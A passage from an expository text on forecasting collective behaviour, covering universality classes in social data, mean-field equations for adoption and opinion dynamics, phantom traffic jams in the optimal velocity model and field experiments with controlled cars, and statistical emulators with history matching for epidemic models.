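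This is harder to predict than chaos, where measuring the starting point more precisely extends the forecast. In Watson and colleagues' system, two starting points can stay close together for a number of rounds that no algorithm can compute, then suddenly move toward different fixed points. As with Moore's particle, knowing the starting point exactly does not help. However, the result depends on an infinite grid and a system built to imitate a Turing machine, so it gives no reason to expect such behaviour in a model of traffic or opinion.

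### Universality classes in social data

Many models of opinion belong to known universality classes. *Sociophysics models inspired by the Ising model* (2025) reports that some have the same exponents as models of magnets. In *Opinion dynamics on social proximity disordered networks* (2026), agents usually adopt the majority opinion around them, and making the network more disordered moves the threshold for consensus but leaves the exponents unchanged. These results show that universality can survive changes to a model, but not that real societies belong to any of the same classes.

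*Scaling and universality in proportional elections* reported that candidates' votes, measured relative to those of others on the same party list, have the same distribution in different countries and years. Chatterjee, Mitrović and Fortunato (2012), in *Universality in voting behavior*, checked this in 15 countries and found that it held only for those with similar election rules. Santhanam (2024), in *Universal Statistics of Competition in Democratic Elections*, found a common pattern in margins of victory in 32 of 34 countries and interprets deviations as a sign of possible malpractice. That makes the claim hard to refute, since any exception can be attributed to malpractice. *Voter Turnouts Govern Key Electoral Statistics* (2025) reports that margins at different electoral scales follow one curve in India but not in US counties and congressional districts. A distribution that many countries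 share is a looser kind of universality than a shared exponent near a transition.

Researchers have measured exponents directly in city traffic. They count a road as working if traffic on it moves faster than some threshold, and raise the threshold until the network of working roads breaks into disconnected pieces. In *Switch between critical percolation modes in city traffic dynamics* (2017), traffic behaved like a two-dimensional lattice in rush hour and like a network with long-range links at other times. *Geometry of commutes in the universality of percolating traffic flows* (2023) found that weekday mornings in Paris were in a different universality class from weekday evenings and weekends. In Seoul's morning rush hour, the exponent for cluster sizes was about 2.14, according to *Quantifying Traffic Patterns with Percolation Theory* (2025), compared with about 2.05 for two-dimensional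 percolation and 2.5 for a model that ignores geography. If a city can change class within a day, a forecaster has to know what people are doing before choosing an exponent.

The strongest case comes from social media. Notarmuzi, Castellano and colleagues (2021), in *Universality, criticality and complexity of information propagation in social media*, analysed 905 million events on six platforms, including Twitter, Telegram and Weibo. They split each hashtag's activity into bursts wherever the gap between events exceeded a cut-off calculated for each platform, which ranged from about 25 minutes on Twitter to more than eight hours on Telegram. With this adjustment, burst sizes and durations followed nearly the same curves on every platform.

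The exponent for burst size was compatible with 9/4, the value for a model of magnets in which each part has its own bias and also responds to the average of the others. It was far from 3/2, the value for simple contagion, in which a single exposure can be enough for transmission. The exponents for duration and for the relation between size and duration did not match the magnet model's predictions. Notarmuzi and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the distribution of durations, and say that simulations of the model have similar problems. Their explanation is reasonable, but only one of the three exponents directly supports the universality class. Earlier studies, which defined bursts in other ways, had found size exponents from 2 to 4. Individual hashtags were also split about evenly between the magnet model and simple contagion, so even a correct exponent for a whole platform would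 not be enough to determine how a particular hashtag spreads.

Similar curves can also arise when people do not influence one another. *Static heterogeneity generates apparent universality in first-passage bursty dynamics* (2026) attributes some apparent universality to fixed differences between individuals. For example, suppose each person posts independently at random at a steady average rate, and these rates are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. If a researcher records one gap between posts from each person, the number of gaps of length *t* falls off as 1/*t*² for long gaps. This power law has the same exponent whatever the maximum rate, even though the population has no transition.

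Some physicists in the field have become more cautious. *Social Physics*, a manifesto by 22 researchers (Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues, 2026), lists "over-universal claims" among the field's limitations. It recommends looking for regularities that hold under stated conditions rather than immutable laws of society.

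## Mean-field equations and where they fail

A mean-field equation gives the position of a tipping point and the time a behaviour takes to spread, which a critical exponent doesn't. It treats every person as facing the population average, so it needs only one variable however many people there are. The approximation works well for some populations and badly for others.

### From a micro rule to an equation

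Suppose a share *x* of *N* people use an app. Each non-user adopts it at rate *f*(*x*), which means with probability *f*(*x*)d*t* in a short time d*t*, and each user abandons it at rate *g*(*x*). There are *N*(1 − *x*) non-users and *Nx* users, so on average *N*(1 − *x*)*f*(*x*)d*t* people join and *Nxg*(*x*)d*t* leave. Dividing the difference by *N*d*t* gives

d*x*/d*t* = (1 − *x*)*f*(*x*) − *x* *g*(*x*).

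*Binary-state dynamics on complex networks* (Gleeson, 2012) shows that many standard models of opinions, epidemics and new products have micro rules of this kind. In those models, the rates depend on how many of a person's contacts have adopted. The mean-field step replaces that number with the number for an average person.

For example, suppose that about once a week each non-user asks two people at random and installs the app if both have it. Then *f*(*x*) = *x*². Users delete it at a rate of 0.16 a week, whatever anyone else does. The equation becomes

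d*x*/d*t* = (1 − *x*)*x*² − 0.16*x* = −*x*(*x* − 0.2)(*x* − 0.8).

The share stays constant at the fixed points 0, 0.2 and 0.8. Elsewhere it moves:

| Share of users | Joining per week (% of population) | Leaving per week | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 1.6 | −0.7 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 4.8 | +1.5 |
| 80% | 12.8 | 12.8 | 0 |
| 90% | 8.1 | 14.4 | −6.3 |

Twenty per cent is a tipping point, because an app that starts just below it dies out while one that starts just above it grows to 80 per cent. The abandonment rate, *g*, also has a tipping point, at 0.25 a week. The two upper fixed points solve *x*(1 − *x*) = *g*, and *x*(1 − *x*) is never more than 0.25, so if users leave faster than that, the app dies out from any start.

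### Kurtz's theorem

In 1970 the mathematician Thomas Kurtz proved that large populations follow such equations. Bibbona and Sirovich (2017) state the result precisely in *Strong approximation of density dependent Markov chains on bounded domains*. Suppose the rates depend only on the share, the right-hand side of the equation is nowhere infinitely steep, and the starting share approaches *x*₀ as *N* grows. Then for any fixed time *T*, the largest gap up to *T* between the population's share and the equation's solution shrinks to zero with probability 1.

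The gap is typically of order 1/√*N*, as it is when people choose between apps by tossing a coin. For the app at its upper fixed point, the standard deviation is about 52/√*N* percentage points, or about 5 points for 100 people and 0.05 points for a million.

Guarantees for a particular population are much weaker. In *Differential equation approximations for Markov chains*, Darling and Norris (2007) derive an explicit bound on the probability of a large gap between the population and the equation. Applied to the app, the simplest version of their bound guarantees that a million people stay within 5 percentage points of the equation for a week with probability at least 96 per cent. For ten weeks, it guarantees nothing unless the population exceeds 400 trillion. The real gap after ten weeks is usually tiny, but the bound allows every early error to grow exponentially, at a rate set by the steepest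 slope of the equation in either direction, so it treats the pull back towards 80 per cent as a push away.

### Small populations and long times

In a small population, random variation can push the share of users across a tipping point. If 25 people out of 100 start with the app, the equation predicts growth to 80 per cent, but an exact calculation from the micro rule shows that the app has about a one in five probability of dying out first. With 2,500 users out of 10,000, that probability is negligible. *Indirect tipping* (2026) reports that in simulated populations of language models, the size of the committed minority needed to overturn a convention approaches the mean-field value as the population grows.

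A large population can also depart from the equation if it has enough time. In the voter model, each person copies a randomly chosen contact about once a week. If everyone is in contact with everyone else and a share *x* use app B, then users of A switch at rate *x* and users of B switch at rate 1 − *x*. The equation is

d*x*/d*t* = (1 − *x*)*x* − *x*(1 − *x*) = 0,

so a population that starts evenly divided should stay that way. Yet every finite population ends in consensus. The share wanders at random until it reaches 0 or 100 per cent, and then nobody is left to copy the other choice. Redner (2018), in *Reality Inspired Voter Models*, calculates that B wins with probability equal to its starting share, and that consensus takes on average

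*T* = −*N*[(1 − *x*) ln(1 − *x*) + *x* ln *x*]

weeks. From an even split this is *N* ln 2, which is about 13 years for 1,000 people and 13,000 years for a million. After ten years, the million would typically have moved less than 2 percentage points from an even split, so "no change" is a good forecast for them and a bad one for the thousand.

This doesn't contradict Kurtz's theorem, which fixes the time span before letting *N* grow. The time to consensus grows with *N* and eventually exceeds any fixed span. Still, a fixed point of the equation need not be the long-run outcome. Even the app with 80 per cent of the population will eventually lose every user through a long enough run of chance losses, although the expected time until this happens grows roughly exponentially with *N*.

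### Neighbours who resemble each other

The contact process shows how a mean-field equation can fail in a population of any size. Each adopter passes a behaviour to each neighbour who lacks it at rate λ, and abandons it at rate 1. On an endless line everyone has two neighbours, so if a fraction *x* of people are adopters, each person has 2*x* adopting neighbours on average. The mean-field equation is therefore d*x*/d*t* = 2λ*x*(1 − *x*) − *x*. It has a fixed point at 1 − 1/(2λ), which is positive when λ is above 0.5, so according to the equation the behaviour should then survive.

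The true threshold is more than three times as high as the mean-field equation predicts. De Mendonça estimates it at 1.64896 in *Precise critical exponents for the basic contact process*, by extrapolating from exact calculations on rings of up to 20 sites. Nobody has an exact formula, but mathematicians have proved that the threshold lies between 1.539 and 1.942. At λ = 1.5, the mean-field equation predicts that the behaviour will persist indefinitely in two thirds of the population, but it certainly dies out because 1.5 is below the proven lower bound.

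The equation fails because adopters get the behaviour from their neighbours and therefore sit in clusters. Someone in the middle of a cluster has nobody left to persuade. A pair approximation allows for this by keeping track of neighbouring pairs as well as individuals:

1. Let *q* be the probability that an adopter's neighbour is also an adopter. An adopter then has 2(1 − *q*) neighbours left to persuade, so gains and losses balance when 2λ(1 − *q*) = 1. Mean-field sets *q* equal to *x*, which is almost zero when adopters are rare, and this gives λ = 0.5.
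2. A mixed pair becomes a pair of adopters at rate λ. A pair of adopters becomes mixed at rate 2, since either member may abandon the behaviour. When these changes balance, there are λ/2 adopter pairs for every mixed pair.
3. Each adopter pair gives two cases of an adopter next to an adopter, and each mixed pair gives one of an adopter next to a non-adopter. So *q* = λ/(λ + 1).
4. Putting this into the first condition gives 2λ/(λ + 1) = 1, so the threshold is λ = 1.

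This is closer but still too low. Step 2 assumes that when adopters are rare, a non-adopter with an adopter on one side almost never has another on the other side. But on a line, clusters of adopters often contain one-person gaps, which the pair approximation can't represent.

It works much better on networks with few closed triangles of contacts. Ferreira and Ferreira (2013), in *Critical behavior of the contact process on small-world networks*, simulated networks where people have six contacts on average. For some of these, they linked each person on a ring to the six nearest people, then redirected a fraction of the links to random places. The table gives the threshold as an adopter's total rate of attempts across all contacts, which is 2λ on the line.

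| Network | Mean-field | Pair approximation | Simulation or exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, two contacts each | 1 | 2 | 3.30 |
| Ring, 1% of links redirected | 1 | 1.2 | 1.77 |
| Ring, 10% of links redirected | 1 | 1.2 | 1.45 |
| Random links, six contacts each | 1 | 1.2 | 1.22 |

The average number of contacts is the same in the last three rows, so it can't explain why the thresholds differ. Ferreira and Ferreira also found that the critical exponents on all three networks agreed with mean-field theory, although the thresholds did not.

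### Unequal numbers of contacts

In a star network, one hub is in contact with 1,000 people who have no other contacts. Suppose the hub uses app B, everyone else uses A, and they all follow the voter model. The mean-field equation predicts that 99.9 per cent will keep using A. But the others can copy only the hub, and Redner shows that B has a 50 per cent chance of taking over completely.

The right average weights people by their number of links. The hub has 1,000 links and the others have 1,000 in total, so B's weighted share is one half, which is exactly its chance of winning.

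Degree-resolved equations use this idea more generally, with a separate equation for each number of contacts (a person's "degree"). For the contact process, let *x*ₖ be the share of adopters among people with *k* contacts and θ the weighted share in the whole population. Then

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = λ*k*θ(1 − *x*ₖ) − *x*ₖ.

When adopters are rare, averaging these equations with weights proportional to *k* gives d*θ*/d*t* = (λ⟨*k*²⟩/⟨*k*⟩ − 1)θ, where the angle brackets denote averages over the population. The threshold is λ = ⟨*k*⟩/⟨*k*²⟩. If 90 per cent of people have 5 contacts and 10 per cent have 55, the average is 10, and an equation that ignores these differences puts the threshold at 0.1. The degree-resolved threshold is 10/325, or about 0.03. This gap between thresholds depends on the micro rule. If each adopter divides a fixed number of attempts among all contacts, as in the networks that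 Ferreira and Ferreira studied, unequal numbers of contacts leave the mean-field threshold unchanged.

Degree-resolved equations still treat contacts as independent, which can be badly wrong around hubs. A hub that abandons a behaviour can quickly pick it up again from people it has just persuaded. *Critical infection rates for contact processes on open clusters of oriented percolation* (2014) cites a proof by Shirshendu Chatterjee and Rick Durrett that the threshold on random networks with power-law numbers of contacts is zero. But the formula above gives a positive threshold for the ones where ⟨*k*²⟩ is finite.

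One can combine the two repairs or add more detail. If nobody has more than 50 contacts, Gleeson's degree-resolved mean-field system has 51 equations and his pair approximation has 151. A more accurate version, which tracks how many of each person's contacts have adopted, has 2,652, but all three are still shortcuts. More detail does not always improve accuracy. *Heterogeneous pair-approximation for the contact process on complex networks* (2014) reports that for many networks, a simple pair approximation that ignores differences in degree is more accurate than one that includes them.

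### Populations spread out in space

If people mostly influence others nearby, a single share also hides where the adopters are. A continuum equation replaces it with a share *x*(*s*, *t*) at each place *s* and time *t*. Suppose people live along a road, and each adopter makes two attempts a week to persuade people whose distance has a standard deviation of 1 km. For a share that varies smoothly along the road, the average share that a person at *s* encounters is about *x* + ½∂²*x*/∂*s*², so if adopters abandon the behaviour at rate 1,

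∂*x*/∂*t* = (1 − *x*)(2*x* + ∂²*x*/∂*s*²) − *x*.

If the equation omits the second derivative, the share of adopters grows exponentially at first. Adding it turns a local outbreak into a front that moves along the road at about 2 km a week, so the number of adopters grows in proportion to time. Both versions predict that half the population will eventually adopt, but on a long road they give very different dates for when that happens.

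Darling and Norris note that spatial equations can also arise as limits of random models with many particles, and traffic engineers use similar equations for the density of cars. This equation still averages over the people near each place, and it needs many of them within reach of one another. It would therefore not give the correct threshold on a line where everyone has two neighbours.

### Errors near a tipping point

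Every approximation contains some error, and near a tipping point a small error can lead to a very large error in the forecast. In the first example, the app's upper fixed point is (1 + √(1 − 4*g*))/2, where *g* is the abandonment rate. The table shows what happens if the true rate is slightly higher than the forecaster thinks.

| Assumed abandonment rate | Predicted share | True share if the rate is 1% higher | True share if it is 2% higher |
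|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 80% | 79.7% | 79.5% |
| 0.2475 | 55% | 50.5% | 0% |

The same amplification applies to errors from clustering or differences between people. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) derives this amplification for cascades among language-model agents, where the factor multiplying small errors grows without limit at the tipping point.

### Checking before relying on the equation

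A forecaster can check some of this without simulating the population. The equation shows how close the population is to a tipping point. Changing each rate by its plausible error, as in the table, shows whether the prediction still holds. If the predicted change is zero or very slow, the forecaster should compare it with the random drift expected over the same period.

Another check is how much the rates of change vary among the arrangements that an approximation averages together. In *Edge-based mean-field approximation of dynamics on networks*, Timár, Ward and Simon (2026) group arrangements that have the same number of adopters and the same number of each kind of pair, then replace their different rates with the group's average. The less the rates vary within a group, the closer the result is to exact. An equation for the share of adopters alone uses larger groups because it ignores the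 pairs. On the ring of five, such a group includes arrangements that lead to different shares a week later. Finding two such arrangements is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the error is large, since one of them may be very rare.

Gleeson, Melnik and colleagues (2010), in *Accuracy of Mean-Field Theory for Dynamics on Real-World Networks*, ran the contact process on 21 real networks, choosing λ each time so that degree-resolved equations predicted adoption by half the network. The average number of contacts that a node's *neighbours* have was a better guide to the equations' accuracy than the average number that nodes themselves have. The equations were accurate for a map of the internet, even though it had only four links per node on average. A neighbour with many other contacts is hardly affected by any one of them, so treating a node and its neighbour as independent introduces little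 error.

Gleeson and colleagues tested this explanation on random networks without clustering or communities, where each node had either 3 or 12 contacts and the average was always 4.8. The error was largest when nodes with 3 contacts were linked only to one another, and it shrank when they were linked to nodes with 12.

The pair approximation is also worth solving as a check on the mean-field equations. In *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback* (2026), mean-field equations predicted large oscillations on several networks where simulations showed none, and the pair approximation was closer. But agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both can be wrong. When every agent was in contact with every other, both predicted indefinite oscillations that the simulated populations did not sustain.

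## Phantom traffic jams

Traffic researchers call a jam that forms without an accident, a junction or a narrowing of the road a "phantom" jam. On a ring road that no car enters or leaves, the average density of traffic never changes, so an equation for the average alone can't predict a jam. Predicting one requires knowing whether cars that start evenly spaced stay that way. Phantom jams are a standard example of emergence, yet anyone who knows the rule drivers follow can work out on paper at what densities they form.

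### From a driver's rule to a condition for jams

Masako Bando and colleagues published the optimal velocity model in 1995. Each driver has a preferred speed *V*(*h*), which rises with the distance *h* to the car ahead. The driver accelerates or brakes in proportion to the difference between that speed and the current speed *v*:

d*v*/d*t* = *a*[*V*(*h*) − *v*].

The sensitivity *a* measures how quickly drivers adjust. Bando, Hasebe and colleagues, in *Analysis of Optimal Velocity Model with Explicit Delay*, analyse what happens to evenly spaced cars on a ring. With no reaction delay, the calculation goes as follows:

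1. Put *N* cars on a ring of length *L*, each at distance *b* = *L*/*N* from the next and driving at speed *V*(*b*). Nobody has a reason to speed up or slow down, so this even flow can continue forever.
2. Shift each car *n* by a small amount *y*ₙ. For small shifts, only the slope of *V* at *b* matters. Call it *f* = *V*′(*b*). The shifts then follow *y*ₙ″ = *a*[*f*(*y*ₙ₊₁ − *y*ₙ) − *y*ₙ′], where car *n* + 1 is the one ahead.
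3. Any pattern of shifts is a sum of waves of the form e^(iα*n* + *zt*), where α is 2π/*N* times a whole number. Putting one wave into the equation gives *z*² + *az* = *af*(e^(iα) − 1). The wave grows if the real part of *z* is positive.
4. For long waves, α is small and the real part of *z* is approximately (*f*/*a*)(*f* − *a*/2)α². This is positive exactly when *f* is greater than *a*/2. Shorter waves need a steeper slope to grow, so the long ones become unstable first.

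Evenly spaced traffic on a long ring is therefore unstable when *V*′(*h*) > *a*/2. Jams form if drivers' preferred speed depends strongly on the distance to the car ahead but they are slow to adopt it. Each driver then reacts late and overcorrects, so a slow disturbance grows as it passes from car to car. If *V*′ and *a* are both 1, a driver can enlarge a disturbance by up to 15 per cent, and 20 such drivers in a row can make it about 18 times larger.

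A common choice in simulations is *V*(*h*) = tanh(*h* − 2) + tanh 2, in arbitrary units. Its slope is 1/cosh²(*h* − 2), which is 1 at *h* = 2, so even flow at that distance is unstable if *a* is below 2. On a ring of only 20 cars, the longest possible wave is slightly too short for the approximation in step 4, so the exact threshold is 1.95. Nakanishi, Itoh and colleagues (1996) simulated 20 cars on a ring of length 40 in *Solvable Optimal Velocity Models and Asymptotic Trajectory*. They used *a* = 1, well below this threshold, and stop-and-go traffic appeared.

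With the same ring and the same drivers, the number of cars decides whether even flow lasts:

| Cars on the ring | Distance between cars | Slope *V*′ | Even flow when *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.07 | Stable |
| 20 | 2 | 1 | Unstable |
| 30 | 1.33 | 0.66 | Unstable |
| 40 | 1 | 0.42 | Stable |

Traffic is unstable only when the ring holds 15 to 35 cars. With fewer cars, drivers are already near top speed and hardly react to small changes in distance, and with more, they all move very slowly. *On the Controversy around Daganzo's Requiem for and Aw-Rascle's Resurrection* (2008) reports the same pattern for realistic choices of *V*.

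For motorways, Bando and colleagues use *a* = 2 per second and a function *V* based on Japanese data, whose slope peaks at 1.44 per second when cars are 25 metres apart. With these values, an even flow of traffic is unstable under the condition when cars are between about 18 and 32 metres apart, or at densities between 31 and 56 cars per kilometre. In their simulations, adding a reaction delay of up to 0.2 seconds had much the same effect as making drivers slightly less sensitive.

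The model unrealistically places no upper limit on acceleration. *A Saturation-Based Optimal Velocity Model for Traffic Flow Dynamics* (2025) corrects this. When traffic is flowing almost evenly, the corrected model behaves like the original with a different sensitivity, so the same kind of condition should still apply.

### When, where and how large

The condition *V*′ > *a*/2 does not predict when or where a jam will form. The equation for *z* gives a growth rate. In the example with 20 cars and *a* = 1, the fastest-growing wave doubles in size about every nine units of time. But if the initial disturbance is a thousand times smaller, the jam forms about 90 units later. The jam's location also depends on such small disturbances, which nobody measures on a real road.

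The calculation can't predict the size of the jam, because it assumes small shifts and fails once cars brake hard. Bando and colleagues found in simulations that the speeds and distances inside and outside a fully developed jam depend only on *a* and *V*, however the traffic started. Nakanishi and colleagues then derived some of these properties by hand. They assumed that every car repeats the movements of the car ahead after a fixed delay *T*, which reduces the equations for all the cars to one. If drivers want to stop when the car ahead is closer than some critical distance and go at top speed when it is farther away, *T* is about 1.59/*a*. The speed at which the jam moves backwards follows from *T*.

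The distances between the cars must add up to the length of the ring, so one can also estimate how many cars are in jams at any time. This estimate doesn't give the number of separate jams.

### Continuum equations

Traffic engineers often treat cars as a fluid with density ρ. The simplest equation of this kind, the Lighthill-Whitham-Richards model, assumes that drivers instantly adopt a speed *U*(ρ) that depends only on the density around them:

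∂ρ/∂*t* + ∂[ρ*U*(ρ)]/∂*x* = 0.

*Structural Properties of the Stability of Jamitons* (Ramadan, Rosales and Seibold, 2019) explains why this equation can't produce phantom jams. The equation's solutions obey a maximum principle, so the density never rises above its highest starting value or falls below its lowest. If the density starts between 38 and 42 cars per kilometre everywhere, it stays in that range. The optimal velocity model gives the same result for drivers who adjust instantly, because *V*′ cannot exceed *a*/2 if *a* is infinite.

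According to *Empirical Features of Congested Traffic States and Their Implications for Traffic Modeling*, the equation is still useful for describing how fully developed jams travel, but it does not describe how they emerge, although growing waves do occur on stretches of motorway without ramps.

Second-order models add an equation for the speed *u*, so that drivers need time to adjust. In the version that Ramadan and colleagues study,

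∂(*u* + *H*(ρ))/∂*t* + *u* ∂(*u* + *H*(ρ))/∂*x* = (*U*(ρ) − *u*)/τ.

Here τ is the adjustment time, and the "hesitation function" *H* describes how much drivers slow down immediately when traffic gets denser. Uniform flow is stable if *H*′(ρ) + *U*′(ρ) ≥ 0. Since *U* falls as density rises, the immediate reaction must be at least as strong as the eventual one. If drivers brake too little at first, small disturbances grow into travelling waves called "jamitons". With the functions that Ramadan and colleagues chose, partly to fit sensor data, this happens between roughly 32 and 86 cars per kilometre of lane.

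This model also cannot predict which waves appear first as a jam forms, because shorter waves always grow faster in it, even waves shorter than a car. To make that prediction, researchers have to add the size of a vehicle and an assumption about random disturbances.

### Jams on a circuit

Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues (2008) tested whether phantom jams are caused by undetected bottlenecks, as some traffic engineers have argued. They had 22 cars drive on a flat ring road 230 metres round, with no junctions and no overtaking. Drivers amplified small variations in the speed of the cars ahead until a wave travelled round the ring, according to *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium* (Ameli, McQuade and colleagues, 2024). *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2009) reports that cars drove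 evenly for roughly ten minutes before a jam appeared.

Testing for a threshold requires more than one density, so Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, varied the number of cars from 10 to 40 on a ring 314 metres in circumference, inside a baseball stadium. Students drove identical cars with a target speed of 30 km/h, and a laser scanner in the middle tracked them. Traffic flowed freely with 25 cars or fewer, and jams formed with 28 or more. In one session with 30 cars, a jam of stopped or nearly stopped cars moved backwards around the ring at about 20 km/h, as jams do on motorways. The critical density was thus between 80 and 90 cars per kilometre.

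These figures come mostly from the second day. On the first day, the variation in speed did not increase with the number of cars, even in sessions with 30 and 35. Tadaki and colleagues thought the drivers had been extremely cautious and kept only the warm-up sessions from that day. Dropping data after seeing the results makes the threshold less certain. But the stability condition depends on the micro rule, and cautious drivers follow a different one, so the theory would predict a different outcome. Caution also makes the session with 40 cars, in which traffic flowed evenly, hard to interpret. Some models predict even flow at very high densities, but the drivers may just have been careful.

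On a Japanese motorway where free traffic moves at about 120 km/h, jams begin at roughly 25 cars per kilometre. Tadaki and colleagues consider this consistent with their result, because cars on the circuit drove at a third of that speed and needed about a third of the distance. The motorway version of the optimal velocity model gives a fairly close figure of 31 cars per kilometre. This is good support for a formula with two inputs, though researchers had based both on traffic data. A stricter test would be to measure *a* and *V* for a group of drivers and then predict, before putting them on the ring, how many cars would cause a jam.

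### Removing the waves

If jams come from drivers amplifying disturbances, one car that strongly damps them should be enough to prevent a jam on a small ring. In the example with *V*′ = *a* = 1, that car would have to pass on less than about an eighteenth of a disturbance to offset the amplification by 20 ordinary drivers.

In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tried this on a 260-metre ring with 21 or 22 cars. They waited for a wave to appear and then changed how one car drove. In experiment A, a computer held the car at a set speed whenever that was safe. In B, a trained human tried to do the same. In C, the computer estimated the average speed from the car's recent speeds. The table compares traffic just after the wave appeared with the best period under control.

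| Experiment | Standard deviation of speed (m/s) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Hard braking (per car per km) | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.31 → 0.64 | 24.6 → 14.1 | 8.58 → 0.12 | 1,827 → 2,085 |
| B | 2.36 → 1.19 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 1,828 → 2,008 |
| C | 3.85 → 1.74 | 29.0 → 20.9 | 9.66 → 2.47 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

Choosing the best period exaggerates the improvement, and in C slightly fewer cars got round. There is still strong evidence that the controlled car caused the improvement, because in A and B the wave came back when the car's driver returned to normal driving. In A it also came back when the researchers set the car's speed to 8 m/s, slightly faster than the traffic could go, and faded again when they reduced it to 7.5 m/s.

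Motorways have several lanes, so other drivers can move into any gap that a controlled car leaves. In November 2022 the CIRCLES consortium of universities and companies put 100 controlled cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, where 276 cameras covered a 4.2-mile stretch. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports on one of these cars, which used its own control method. Speed variance was 50 per cent lower over the 1.4 kilometres behind the car than in front of it. The effect was strongest within 200 to 400 metres, and oscillations reappeared about 600 metres back.

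That is a remarkable effect for one car in four lanes of traffic, but it was observed on only one morning, and traffic in front of a car can differ from traffic behind it for other reasons. For the whole fleet, Ameli and colleagues say only that preliminary analyses suggest a measurable impact. The project aimed to improve the energy efficiency of motorway traffic by at least 10 per cent. According to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025), judging whether it succeeded depends heavily on models that estimate energy use from how the cars moved.

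Planning the test required both shortcuts and simulation. The planners used simple arithmetic to work out that if all 100 cars drove the same 34-minute loop, they would add about 176 cars an hour at each traffic light on it, including one where only 355 cars an hour turned left. They therefore split the fleet between two routes. To check for queues on the ramps and for controlled cars bunching together, they used an agent-based model of the actual road, calibrated with local traffic data. They could not use the stability condition for these checks because it does not include ramps or traffic lights.

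More recent experiments also show that small changes in driving affect the whole line of cars. In *Multisource human-in-the-loop digital twin testbed for connected and autonomous vehicles* (2026), seven vehicles, some automated and some with human drivers, followed a leader whose speed fluctuated. The automated vehicles damped the fluctuations, while the human drivers amplified them. *Learning to Car-Follow Using an Inertia-Oriented Driving Technique* (2025) tested drivers on a closed circuit before and after a course in smoother driving. After the course, their speeds varied less and they used less fuel, but they kept larger distances and so took up more road. Some of the improvement may be due to practice.

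### Are phantom jams weakly emergent?

In the optimal velocity model, four lines of algebra are enough to show whether uniform traffic flow will break down into jams. Since this takes no simulation, the onset of jams is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, at least in this model.

The algebra shows only that small disturbances grow, not that they end in stop-and-go traffic. Researchers discovered the stop-and-go pattern in simulations, and Nakanishi and colleagues had already seen it there when they built their calculation on it. But for simple choices of *V*, researchers can now derive the shape of the jam without simulation.

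The condition is less useful near the threshold. With 28 to 30 cars on their circuit, Tadaki and colleagues saw both free flow and jams at the same density. In such cases, uniform flow can survive small disturbances but not large ones, so a forecaster also needs to know how large the disturbances are and what happens when they are too large for the algebra to describe.

The history of an individual jam is a better candidate for weak emergence. Its early part can still be predicted without simulation, because the formula for the waves gives every car's position directly as long as the shifts are small. After that, drivers brake hard and small jams merge into bigger ones. Nobody seems to have a general formula for which cars will be stuck in which jam an hour later, though there is no proof that none exists.

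## Emulators and equation-free methods

The optimal velocity model is simple enough to analyse on paper, but many agent-based models are not. Covasim, which planners in more than a dozen countries used during the COVID-19 pandemic, gives each agent contacts at home, at work or school and in the community, and its own course of illness. Nobody has an exact equation for calculating next week's deaths in Covasim from this week's. But a run takes only about 30 seconds, so some simulation is practical. Forecasters can try to reduce the amount they need by running the model at a few hundred settings and estimating the results at other settings statistically, or by simulating short bursts and skipping the time in between.

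### Emulators

An emulator is a fast statistical model that researchers fit to the inputs and outputs of a slow simulation. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar results. Suppose researchers expect an epidemic to infect 1,000 people, with a standard deviation of 400, before running anything. They run the simulation once and get 1,500. For a new setting whose result has correlation *r* with that run, the Gaussian process predicts 1,000 + 500*r*, with a standard deviation of 400√(1 − *r*²).

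| Correlation with the run | Predicted infections | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (very similar setting) | 1,450 | 174 |
| 0.5 | 1,250 | 346 |
| 0.1 (very different setting) | 1,050 | 398 |

With more runs, the formula combines them all, and the error bars are narrow near existing runs and wide elsewhere. The accuracy of the error bars depends on the assumed correlations, which researchers usually estimate from the same runs.

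Most agent-based models involve chance, so the same setting gives different results each time. *Uncertainty Quantification for Agent Based Models* (2024) therefore recommends running each setting several times and fitting a second Gaussian process to the variance. In *History matching of a complex epidemiological model of human immunodeficiency virus transmission* (2016), Andrianakis, Vernon and colleagues did this for a model of HIV in Uganda with 22 inputs and 18 outputs, and needed 43 per cent fewer runs than with an earlier version of their method.

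Emulators can greatly reduce computation. *Gaussian process emulation to improve efficiency of computationally intensive multidisease models* cites an emulator for a model of individual microbes that was about 220 times as efficient as the model and explained 83 to 99 per cent of the variance in the model's outputs.

### Ruling out settings

Before using a model to forecast, researchers have to find settings that fit what has already happened. History matching does this by elimination. Each setting gets an implausibility score:

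implausibility = |observed value − emulator's prediction| / √(total variance)

The total variance is the sum of the variances from the emulator's uncertainty, the measurement error and the model's simplifications. Researchers typically discard a setting if it scores above 3. Suppose 100 people died and the emulator predicts 160 deaths. If the total standard deviation is 15, the setting scores 60/15 = 4, so they discard it. If the standard deviation is 40, the score is only 1.5, and they keep the setting because the emulator's prediction is still too uncertain to rule it out. The researchers then run the model at some of the remaining settings, fit a better emulator and repeat.

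In *Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching*, O'Gara, Kerr and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a version of Covasim in which 225,000 agents represent the Seattle area. Four parameters were uncertain: the transmission rate, how much transmission fell in workplaces and the community, how much it fell in care homes, and how much more likely people with symptoms were to get tested. They first ran the model 25 times at each of 50 parameter settings. With 40 possible values for each parameter, there were 2.56 million combinations, which the emulator could check in minutes. Running the model on all of them would have taken nearly two and a half years.

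| Round | Highest score allowed | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 7.23% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 5.58% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.14% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.82% |

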